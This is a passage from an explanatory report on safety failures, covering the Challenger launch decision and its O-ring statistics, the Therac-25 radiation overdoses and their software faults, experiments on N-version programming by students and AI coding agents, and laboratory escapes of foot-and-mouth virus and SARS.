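The engineers expected the secondary ring to work as a backup for the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, less reliably until 0.33 seconds, and hardly at all after that. Cold hardens the rubber and thickens the grease, so the primary ring would take longer to seal, possibly until the secondary could no longer help. In bench tests that pulled metal away from a ring about as fast as the real joint opened, the ring kept contact at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and had not regained it after ten minutes at 50°F. Boisjoly added that after the cold launch of January 1985 he had seen jet-black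 soot covering up to 110 degrees of the ring's circumference. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F.

Someone on the call objected that gas had also passed a primary ring in October 1985, at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that there had been less soot that time and it was not as black. When he was asked to quantify his concern, he said he could not. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, which might force NASA to wait until April.

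NASA had a point, since 53°F was only the coldest temperature anyone had tried, and nobody had shown that the rings failed below it. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, seems to have had a better argument. He understood that the booster was qualified for use only down to 40°F. Mulloy answered that this limit applied to the fuel's average temperature, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much fuel would barely cool in a few hours, however cold the air was. But he made this argument to the NASA managers beside him while his colleagues in Utah were off the line.

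Those colleagues had asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. One engineer sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Then Jerald Mason, the senior manager, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended the launch, and when a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke. The officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the argument, because Mulloy and his superior at Marshall considered it settled at their level.

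Lund later told the commission that in every earlier review, Marshall had made Thiokol prove that the booster was ready. That night he felt he had to prove that it was not, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". When the burden of proof is reversed in this way, incomplete evidence leads to a launch instead of a delay. The reversal also sets a standard that even a correct warning can't meet. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly at the hearings that five of the joints had held, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

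The same thing happened the next morning with a different hazard, the ice covering the launch tower. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight, but NASA's managers did not take this as an objection to launching. The Presidential Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but criticised NASA for appearing to require proof that launching was unsafe. The ice played no part in the accident.

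### The flights without damage

Both sides argued about temperature from the flights on which the rings had suffered. Among those seven flights there is no clear pattern, since damage occurred at 53°F, at 75°F and at several temperatures in between. The commission added the flights without damage, and the picture changed:

| Temperature of the joint | Flights | Flights with damage to field-joint rings |
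|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

A chart that includes only damaged flights cannot show that most warm launches were harmless. The University of Waterloo has used the episode to teach students the risk of judging a trend from part of the data.

If temperature had no effect and the seven damaged flights fell at random among the 24, the chance that they would include all four cold flights would be about one in 300 (1,140 of the 346,104 possible sets of seven). The chance is about one in 250 if we leave out a warm flight whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. These figures somewhat overstate the strength of the pattern, because the commission chose its dividing line between cold and warm flights after seeing the data. Even so, anyone at the conference could have made the comparison with pencil and paper.

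The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis in 1989. They used logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve to the chance of an event as conditions change. If *p* is the chance of damage to one joint's primary ring and *t* the temperature in Fahrenheit, their curve is approximately

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 *t*.

This gives each joint about a 3% chance of damage at 75°F and about an 82% chance at 31°F, the temperature at which *Challenger* flew. At 31°F, nearly five of the six field joints would be expected to suffer damage. Most damaged rings still hold, so the statisticians also estimated the chances of the later steps, from damage to the primary ring through to failure of the secondary. They estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic failure at 31°F. Waiting for 60°F would have cut it to around 2%.

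These figures are less certain than they look, because the coldest flight in the data was 22 degrees warmer than *Challenger*'s and the curve may not keep its shape that far outside the range. That uncertainty was a reason to wait. If the 13% is about right, *Challenger* was likely to survive the cold, and Mulloy could then have cited a successful launch at 31°F the next time an engineer worried about cold weather.

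### Honest belief or a gamble

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision for years and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. She used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which people come to accept a known departure from a safety standard because nothing bad has followed. In her account, engineers repeatedly saw a sign of danger before the accident, officially acknowledged it, studied it, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. Each time, the shuttle then flew safely, and they judged the next sign against the damage they had already accepted.

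In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) side with Vaughan and stress that the managers who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. The rival explanation, which they call the "amoral calculator" model, is that the managers knowingly took a risk after weighing the benefits of breaking a safety norm against the drawbacks.

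For the years from 1981 to 1985, Vaughan's account fits the evidence better. Thiokol and Marshall wrote down their reasons for accepting the erosion and presented many of them at formal reviews, which they would be unlikely to do if they were hiding a known danger. Boisjoly himself had been comfortable with launches in normal weather, because tests had shown that the rings kept contact in the first moments after ignition. A delay of a day or two would also have harmed NASA far less than the loss of a crew and a spacecraft, so even managers who cared only about NASA's interests would have waited if they had understood the odds.

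But people following procedures in good faith does not explain everything that happened. NASA's rules required Marshall to report a launch constraint to the programme's management in Houston, and Marshall did not. The night before the launch, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers without any new evidence that cold rings would seal, and the commission concluded that they did it to accommodate a major customer. Production pressure seems to have influenced people who were already inclined to believe that the joint would hold. Their belief may have been both sincere and convenient, like TEPCO's belief that the wave was "unrealistic".

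The problem persisted after it became public. Boisjoly wrote after the accident, in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk*, that neither organisation had adequately changed its approach to risk. In 1988 NASA allowed a researcher to study parts of the shuttle. She recalled in the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) that she found the agency's head of mission safety and some of the astronauts worried about the heat-shield tiles.

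On 1 February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing seven more astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had knocked a hole in the front edge of the left wing, and hot air entered through it on the return. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that year that the design rules did not allow the tank to shed foam, yet foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which there were pictures. Managers had come to regard the strikes as a maintenance matter. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the wing, but managers refused. The board wrote of "echoes of Challenger" and found that engineers had again had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

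### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman found that the programme's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

In his 1987 lecture, Feynman recalled asking three engineers and their manager at Marshall to write down the chance that the main engines would cause a flight to fail. All three engineers wrote about 1 in 200. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it. When pressed, he said his confidence was 100%, minus a tiny amount, which he put at 1 in 100,000.

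The range safety officer had to decide whether the shuttle needed explosive charges to destroy it if it went off course. The officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the shuttle's boosters, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature design, and that great care could bring it slightly below 1 in 100. NASA's officials replied that those rockets carried no people, and that with a crew on board the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

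NASA retired the shuttle in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, or about one loss in 68 flights. Two accidents are too few to fix the rate precisely, but they are enough to favour the estimate of 1 in 100 over 1 in 100,000. If the true risk had been 1 in 100, the chance of losing two or more shuttles would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million.

Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early years. Near the end of the programme, NASA's analysts reassessed the early flights using what they had learned since, and estimated the risk at roughly 1 in 10 per flight. At that risk, the chance of 24 safe returns in a row was about 8% (0.9²⁴).

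### What 24 safe flights can prove

Suppose each flight has the same unknown chance *p* of ending in a loss, independently of the others. The chance of *n* safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that 24 safe flights leave plausible, we look for the value at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117.

After 24 successes, NASA could not rule out a loss rate of up to about 12% per flight at the usual 95% confidence level. As a shortcut, the upper limit after *n* successes without a failure is about 3 divided by *n*.

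A run of successes is evidence of safety, but only weak evidence against a moderate risk. The chance of 24 safe flights is about 79% under the engineers' figure and nearly 100% under the managers'. Suppose that, before the first flight, someone thought the two groups equally likely to be right. After 24 safe flights, that person should raise the chance that the managers are right from 50% to only 56%. A loss on the 25th flight then moves the odds to nearly 800 to 1 in favour of the engineers, because a loss would be very unlikely if the risk were as small as the managers claimed.

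The calculation also leaves out most of what NASA had learned, because it counts a flight with a badly burned ring as a plain success. An engineer can learn more from such a near miss than from the safe landing. The result applies only to flights under similar conditions, and none of the 24 had taken off with its joints near freezing.

Proving a very low risk by trial takes far longer than most people would guess:

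| Risk to rule out, at 95% confidence | Flights needed without a loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |

At the shuttle's average rate of about five flights a year, the last row would have taken almost 60,000 years.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the same argument about software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Aviation authorities wanted the most critical aircraft systems to fail less than once in a billion hours (about 114,000 years). Littlewood and Strigini showed that if testers start with no firm opinion and see no failure in a given number of hours, they have only about an even chance of getting through the same number again without a failure. Testing therefore cannot justify confidence in so low a failure rate unless the testers already had very strong grounds for it.

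Engineers can shorten the wait, but each method relies on an assumption. They can run a thousand copies at once, which helps only if the test conditions match real use. They can test parts separately and multiply the results, which assumes that the parts fail independently. Or they can rely on understanding how the system works, as bridge builders do. Feynman favoured this approach, and criticised NASA for assembling the shuttle's main engine before it had studied the materials and components thoroughly. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence helps, but doubted that it could establish such high reliability. They thought society should sometimes decline to build systems that need it.

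### The chance that the argument is wrong

A figure such as 1 in 100,000 therefore nearly always comes from an argument rather than from experience. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), pointed out that the argument may contain a mistake, and that for very small risks this possibility can matter more than the figure itself. The total risk has two parts:

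total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed).

Suppose the argument gives a risk of 1 in 100,000, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1%.

- The first part is 0.99 × 0.00001, or 0.0000099.
- The second part is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001.
- The total is 0.0001099, or about 1 in 9,000.

The total is eleven times the claimed risk, even though the person calculating it was 99% sure of the argument. If more precise engineering let the analysts lower their figure to one in a billion, the total would still be about 1 in 10,000, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. To lower the total, they would have to make a mistake less likely, for instance by finding a separate argument that does not share the same assumptions.

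Both 1% figures are guesses, and other guesses would give a different total. But an analyst who reports only the argument's result is also guessing that the chance of a mistake is zero. The method doesn't justify dismissing every reassuring estimate, since a flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion. How much the correction matters depends on how dangerous the technology would be if the argument failed.

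Thiokol and NASA calculated the maximum possible erosion with a formula fitted to measurements that differed from the curve by as much as a factor of two in either direction. By 1985 a revised version put the maximum at 1.8 millimetres, but the primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 4.3 millimetres on a flight that April. Mulloy explained to the commission that the original model assumed the primary ring would seal, and this one never had. NASA blamed the failure to seal on a leak check done at too low a pressure, raised the pressure and kept flying. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked Mulloy why the result had not made him doubt the same kind of analysis for the field joints. He answered that technicians already checked those at the higher pressure, but the field joint that failed on *Challenger* had passed that check.

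## The Therac-25, 1985 to 1987: software in place of physical interlocks

The company that made the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, relied mostly on software for safety but left software faults out of its first safety analysis. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients. There was no official investigation, so Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

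### Two beams and a turntable

A medical linear accelerator speeds up electrons to destroy tumours. It treats tumours near the surface with the electrons themselves. For deeper ones, it fires the electrons at a target, which gives off X-rays. The Therac-25, which Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) brought to market in late 1982, could do both.

The two modes needed very different beams. In electron mode, magnets swept a weak beam to spread it to a safe concentration. In X-ray mode, a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-rays and absorbed most of them, so the machine needed about 100 times as much electron current to deliver a useful dose. The magnets, the target and the filter sat on a turntable, which rotated the right equipment into the beam's path. In a third position, a mirror and an ordinary light showed the operator where the beam would fall, and the beam was supposed to stay off.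 The great danger was that the strong beam would come on with the turntable in the wrong position.

AECL and a French company, CGR, had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, by adding a computer to machines that hospitals already used without one. The computer made the machines more convenient to use, and they kept their physical interlocks. On the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the sweep of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks guarded the rest of the machine.

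For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware. Three small switches registered the position of the turntable, and the program used their signals to control whether the beam could come on. A single programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from Therac-6 code and leaving little documentation. The same program moved the turntable, checked its position and turned on the beam, so one fault could both cause an error and keep the check from catching it.

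### Six overdoses

On 3 June 1985, a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia, felt a "red-hot sensation" during electron treatment after breast surgery. The technician told her that the machine could not have burned her. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could run in electron mode without spreading the beam, and three days later AECL's engineers said it could not. He later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation. A typical treatment is about 200 rads, and a dose of 500 rads over the whole body kills half the people who receive it. The patient lost her breast and the use of her arm. AECL did not investigate, even after she sued that autumn.

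In Hamilton, Ontario, on 26 July, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator tried four more times, with the same result. An AECL technician later estimated the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. The patient died of her cancer in November. Had she lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the overdose. AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected one of the turntable switches. It changed the design so that a single faulty switch could no longer give the computer the wrong turntable position, and told hospitals that this had made the system safer "by at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. AECL admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure of the cause. In a letter to American users, it asked them to check the turntable by eye for the time being, but did not mention that a patient had been injured.

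In December a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped red patch on her hip. The staff X-rayed her heating pad, but its wires did not match the stripes. AECL wrote back that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused the injury, gave two pages of technical reasons, and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. Its physicist later explained that the staff had ruled out the machine because of the claimed improvement of five orders of magnitude.

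The next accident happened in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, corrected it, and turned on the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a delivered dose of 6 units out of the 202 she had requested, so she told it to proceed. The patient had felt something like hot coffee on his back and was getting up to fetch help when the second dose hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom did not work. Simulations later suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre across. The patient died five months later.

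AECL's engineers ran the machine for a day without reproducing the fault. They told the hospital that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. According to Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, they also said they knew of no such accidents. By then AECL had investigated the injury in Hamilton and received the letter from Yakima, and the woman in Georgia had sued it four months earlier. The engineers suggested that the patient had received an electric shock, but an outside firm found no electrical fault.

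The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction before treating a man with skin cancer on his face. This time the intercom worked, and she heard him moaning for help. He died three weeks later. Hager took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done, until they could trigger "Malfunction 54" again, which happened only when they typed fast. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained this.

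The last overdose was also in Yakima, on 17 January 1987. A man who should have received 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He already had terminal cancer, and died in April from complications related to the overdose. After checking the hardware for a week, AECL examined the program and found a second fault, unrelated to the one in Tyler. The man's burn had the same stripes as the one in 1985, and the hospital concluded only then that the earlier patient had also received an overdose.

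American rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries to the FDA. Each hospital therefore treated its accident as the first, and only AECL was in a position to connect the accidents.

### Learning to press on

Operators in Hamilton, Tyler and Yakima resumed treatment after the machine had stopped in the middle of an overdose. The program classed these stops as "pauses", which signalled a minor problem, so the operator could continue by pressing "P" for "proceed", up to five times in a row. After the other kind of stop, a "suspend", the operator had to reset everything.

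Many error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. A sheet on the side of the machine in Tyler described number 54 as "dose input 2". An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book on software safety, that AECL had expected only its own developers to see these messages.

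The messages were also common. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator in Tyler testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, and that she had been taught in training that there were "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

Her habit was reasonable. To take a hypothetical case, if a machine pauses ten times a day, 250 days a year, the operator sees 5,000 pauses in two years. If only one is dangerous, pressing "P" every time is the right decision 99.98% of the time. Nothing on the screen distinguishes that pause from the others, and each harmless pause strengthens the habit. This is called alarm habituation, and telling operators to be more careful does little to cure it, because they cannot tell when to be careful.

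The dose display added to the danger because the concentrated beam overwhelmed the chambers that measured the radiation, and they gave a low reading. An operator who saw 6 units out of 202 had good reason to think that the patient needed more.

In November 1985, before the accidents in Tyler, Canada's radiation regulator told AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend the treatment. AECL instead reduced the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three. The change the regulator wanted would not have prevented the first burst of radiation in Tyler, but it might have prevented the second.

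### A correction within eight seconds

The fault in Tyler was a race condition, an error that occurs only when parts of a program running side by side finish in a certain order.

- The operator typed "x" by mistake and moved the cursor to the bottom line of the screen. The program took this as a sign that she had finished.
- One routine read the mode, loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
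- The operator noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom line before the eight seconds were over.
- The routine was supposed to watch for such changes while it waited. But the wait consisted of several short delays, and the program switched off the marker that told it to watch at the end of the first delay instead of the last. It missed the correction and kept the X-ray settings.
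- Another routine did pick up the correction, and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.

The screen now showed electron mode and the turntable was in the electron position, but the beam was still set for X-rays. Leveson and Turner found no sign of a check that would have detected the mismatch.

The fault occurred only when the operator typed quickly. Before AECL delivered the first machine, operators had complained that entering a treatment took too long, so AECL let them copy values by pressing the return key repeatedly. The operator in Tyler was fast because she was experienced, which made her more likely than a beginner to trigger the fault.

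### A counter that returned to zero

The fault in Yakima was simpler. While the machine was getting ready, a routine ran several hundred times, each time adding one to a number in memory. The program checked the turntable only if that number was not zero.

The counter was stored in one byte, which can hold only values from 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 returned it to 0, so the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. In January 1987 the operator had used the mirror position to line up the patient. Pressing "set" should then have returned the turntable to its treatment position, but he apparently pressed it at the exact moment the counter was at zero. The beam came on at full energy with the mirror in its path and nothing to spread it.

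To correct the fault, AECL made the program store a fixed number other than zero on each pass instead of adding one.

### What the tests could find

AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. AECL had done a small amount of testing on a simulator and most of the rest on the complete machine.

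To find the first fault, a tester would have had to choose the wrong mode, reach the bottom of the screen, go back and correct the entry within eight seconds, and measure the radiation instead of trusting the display. The second fault was also hard to catch, even for someone who suspected the "set" button. If one press in 256 coincides with the zero, a tester who presses the button 100 times at random moments has about a two in three chance (0.996¹⁰⁰) of seeing nothing wrong.

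Ed Miller of the FDA wrote in 1987 that testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting at a precise moment. Manufacturers therefore had to ensure that such errors could not be catastrophic when they occurred. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, agreed with Littlewood and Strigini that statistical testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

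AECL's testing was still at fault. A programmer who read the line that added one to a one-byte number, and knew what zero meant to the program, could have found the second fault without running the machine. The company also had trouble testing its repairs. In 1987 AECL submitted data to show that it had fixed the editing fault, but an FDA reviewer found that the data "prove the exact opposite result". AECL said a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

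### Blown fuses in Chicago

After the accidents in Tyler, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same fault. The centre used the machine to teach students. Whenever a new class arrived, fuses blew and breakers tripped as often as three times a week, but months could then pass without trouble. Borger found that the students made unusual mistakes and corrections, and that certain sequences of corrections triggered the same programming fault and blew the fuses. On the Therac-20, independent circuits kept the beam off when this happened, so nobody received an overdose.

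AECL's engineers had borrowed routines from the Therac-20 to handle electron mode, which the quality assurance manager apparently did not know until after the accidents. The Therac-20's years of service in hospitals made its code seem safer than new code, but its good record came from its hardware as well as its software, and AECL had carried over only the software. Blown fuses on the Therac-20 had been near misses, though they looked like a nuisance at the time.

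Leveson uses the case to distinguish reliability from safety. The Therac-25's software was highly reliable, since it worked tens of thousands of times before it harmed anyone. But safety depends on what happens when a program fails. The same software failure that killed patients on the Therac-25 only blew a fuse on the older Therac-20, which had physical interlocks.

### Numbers without the software

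AECL had carried out its safety analysis in March 1983 using a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works backwards through the failures that could cause it. The company assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained. The only computer errors it counted were those caused by faulty components and by random disturbances such as stray particles. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, and the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying either figure.

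The figure of 1 in 100 billion may not have been absurd as an estimate of how often a broken part would make the computer choose the wrong energy. But the label in the diagram was "Computer selects wrong energy", which a reader would take to include every cause.

The claim that safety had improved 100,000 times after Hamilton had a similar weakness. Leveson and Turner suggest that AECL may have taken the chance of a switch failing, typically 1 in 100,000, and combined it with the other interlocks. That calculation makes sense only if a switch caused the accident, but the program probably did, since the first injury in Hamilton resembled the last one in Yakima. The claim then discouraged the hospital in Yakima from suspecting the machine after the next accident.

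After the accidents, AECL completed another safety analysis that did include software, but it used one generic failure rate for every kind of software fault. Leveson and Turner compare this to giving every possible failure of a car the same probability.

Leveson (2017) went further in *The Therac-25*, arguing that nobody can put a meaningful probability on a specific software flaw. In every software accident she had studied, she wrote, decision makers had relied on a risk assessment to conclude that the accident could not happen. She contrasts this with the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence and no predicted probabilities. Before the programme began in 1963, the navy lost about one submarine every three years. In the following 54 years, it lost none of the submarines in the programme. This shows that engineers can manage without predicted probabilities.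 Her experience of accidents is weaker evidence that these probabilities do harm, because accident investigators rarely see the assessments that turned out to be right.

### Repairing the machine

After the discovery in Tyler, AECL first told hospitals to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and secure the switch underneath with electrical tape. Its letter did not explain why. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard, and in May 1986 it declared the machine defective.

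By early 1987 the FDA no longer believed that fixing individual faults would be enough. In February the American and Canadian authorities had AECL tell hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment, and the suspension lasted until August. The final plan corrected both faults, but its most important changes were physical. A new circuit shut off the beam after a single pulse that was too strong, whatever the software did, and a separate sensor measured the position of the turntable. A consultant to the clinic in Hamilton had recommended such a sensor in September 1985. A hospital in Vancouver had added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant.

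Miller could not promise that the FDA had found every dangerous fault in the program, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe if another fault appeared.

### Several programs instead of one

Engineers who wanted to rely on software also proposed N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. If the teams make different mistakes, the correct programs outvote a faulty one. The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate, said the method's "fundamental conjecture" was that independent work would make shared errors unlikely.

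In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases before running on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed in only 0.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times; if failures were independent, about 127 would be expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

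Avizienis and three of his former students called the experiment's programming casual, its testing inadequate and the problem it used too small to allow much variety. They also cited their own study, in which programmers removed 82 faults before the programs were accepted and only one pair of those faults was identical.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' earlier experiments, where figures existed. The critics had also counted the wrong thing, because a vote goes wrong when programs fail together, and different faults can make programs fail on the same difficult input. The critics' study had not tested whether programs fail independently. When a NASA group that included one of the critics tested this with 20 programs, it also had to reject the assumption of independence.

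The reply is convincing on independence. The critics fairly objected that students working on a small problem may not represent professionals, but they had no data showing that professionals' programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that the independence assumption failed for this one problem, and that without further evidence nobody should trust a safety calculation that relies on it.

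*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used the original specification and obtained 48 programs that passed the first 200 cases.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Inputs on which at least two failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 127 | about 115 |
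| Average failures per million, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, vote among three | about 40 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

(The last row follows from the predicted number of shared failures, divided among all possible pairs of programs and multiplied by the three pairs in each group of three.)

Voting removed about two thirds of the AI programs' failures, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. But if the failures had been independent, voting would have reduced them more than a thousandfold. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, and the failures overlapped even across programming languages and different companies' agents. Choosing better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found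 that more accurate models were also more likely to make the same mistakes.

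## Laboratory escapes: pathogens that passed through high-level containment

Unlike the Therac-25, which could harm only the patient lying under it, a germ that escapes a laboratory can multiply, so the harm may keep growing long after the original failure. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian et al., 2026) dates the first published laboratory accident to 1893, when a researcher accidentally injected himself with tetanus bacteria. The origin of COVID-19 is disputed, but investigators have traced several other outbreaks to laboratories with little doubt.

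### Four levels of containment

Health authorities sort germs into four risk groups, according to how badly they harm people, how easily they spread and whether doctors can prevent or treat the disease. Laboratories have four biosafety levels (BSL), from BSL-1 for harmless microbes to BSL-4 for agents such as the Ebola virus. The level required depends on both the germ's risk group and what scientists do with the germ, since both affect the danger.

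Two sets of doors separate a BSL-3 laboratory from other rooms. Fans keep the air pressure inside lower than outside, so air leaks in rather than out, and fine filters clean the air that leaves. Scientists work at safety cabinets, enclosed benches that draw air away from the worker's face. In some laboratories they must change clothes and shower before going home. Staff sterilise solid waste in an autoclave, a pressurised steam oven, and treat liquid waste with heat or chemicals. These measures all depend on training and written procedures.

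Protective clothing and strict rules make work at BSL-3 slow. Scientists therefore often inactivate a sample, which means killing the germs in it while preserving the properties they want to study, and then continue in an ordinary BSL-2 laboratory.

Cabinets and filters stop germs that travel through the air, but not germs that leave by other routes. At Pirbright in England, germs probably escaped through a drain. In Beijing and Atlanta, people carried out tubes of germs they believed were dead.

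### Pirbright, 2007: a drain that nobody would pay for

Foot-and-mouth disease, which causes painful blisters in cattle, sheep and pigs, devastated British farming in 2001. On 3 August 2007 officials confirmed the disease on a beef farm in Surrey, and three days later on a second farm. Both farms were within five kilometres of Pirbright, the only site in the country authorised to handle the live virus. Laboratories used the strain, and experts did not believe it was circulating in nature.

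Two organisations shared the site. The Institute for Animal Health, a public research body, used small amounts of virus in laboratories that were old and well below the expected standard. Merial, a company that made vaccines, had a state-of-the-art plant and grew 12,000 litres of the strain in the weeks when the cattle must have caught it. The microbiologist Brian Spratt led a review for the government. Spratt (2007), in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, reported no faults in the air handling or filters of either organisation. His main concern was the drainage, which worked in three stages:

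- Merial treated its liquid waste with chemicals, which probably left some of the virus alive.
- The waste flowed through old pipes, which joined those from the institute.
- A plant run by the institute added caustic soda to kill any remaining virus before the waste reached the public sewer.

The pipes therefore carried live virus and had to be sealed as tightly as the laboratory itself. Government inspectors had counted them as part of the containment, but nobody seems to have inspected them thoroughly and regularly. After the outbreak, investigators found defects in the pipes and manholes and concluded that they had very likely leaked. Spratt thought the most likely explanation was that virus from Merial contaminated the ground and contractors' vehicles then carried it to the first farm. The Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, also blamed heavy rain, according to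 Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007).

Merial's site director agreed that the company's waste was likely to contain live virus, but the institute's safety officer apparently did not know this. The institute, Merial and the agriculture department had discussed replacing the pipes for several years without finding the money. The department licensed and inspected the site, but it also paid for about 65% of the institute's work. Merial's site director was also its lead safety officer, so one person was responsible for both production and safety.

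This arrangement could fail without anyone breaking a rule. The Health and Safety Executive found that Merial had met its duty to treat waste before releasing it, and the caustic soda plant had previously given no cause for concern. The weak point was the pipe between them, which both organisations needed but neither had paid to replace.

People learned of the escape at Pirbright from sick cattle, not from an alarm. According to The Independent's *Government lab blamed for foot-and-mouth*, hundreds of animals had to be put down, and the authorities restricted the movement of livestock. The source remains uncertain because the virus from the farms differed from Merial's stock at five places in its genetic code and from the institute's at six, too small a difference to show which stock it came from. Spratt also stressed that no experiment had shown live virus passing from Merial through the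 pipes into the soil.

### Beijing, 2004: virus that nobody had checked was dead

SARS killed nearly 800 people before the World Health Organization declared it under control in July 2003. Later that year a laboratory worker in Singapore and another in Taiwan caught it at work, but neither passed it on.

Scientists at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing treated live SARS virus with detergents for half an hour in a BSL-3 laboratory. Researchers who believed the virus was dead then used it in a general laboratory that specialised in diarrhoea viruses. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, report that nobody had evaluated the treatment before relying on it or checked each batch afterwards.

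Two workers from the general laboratory fell ill with SARS-like symptoms in early February 2004, but nobody recognised the disease until investigators tested their blood months later. On 25 March a postgraduate student who studied a different virus in the same laboratory developed a fever. Her mother and a nurse caught the disease while caring for her. China had required daily reports of SARS cases since the epidemic, but it dropped the requirement on 1 April, a week after the student fell ill.

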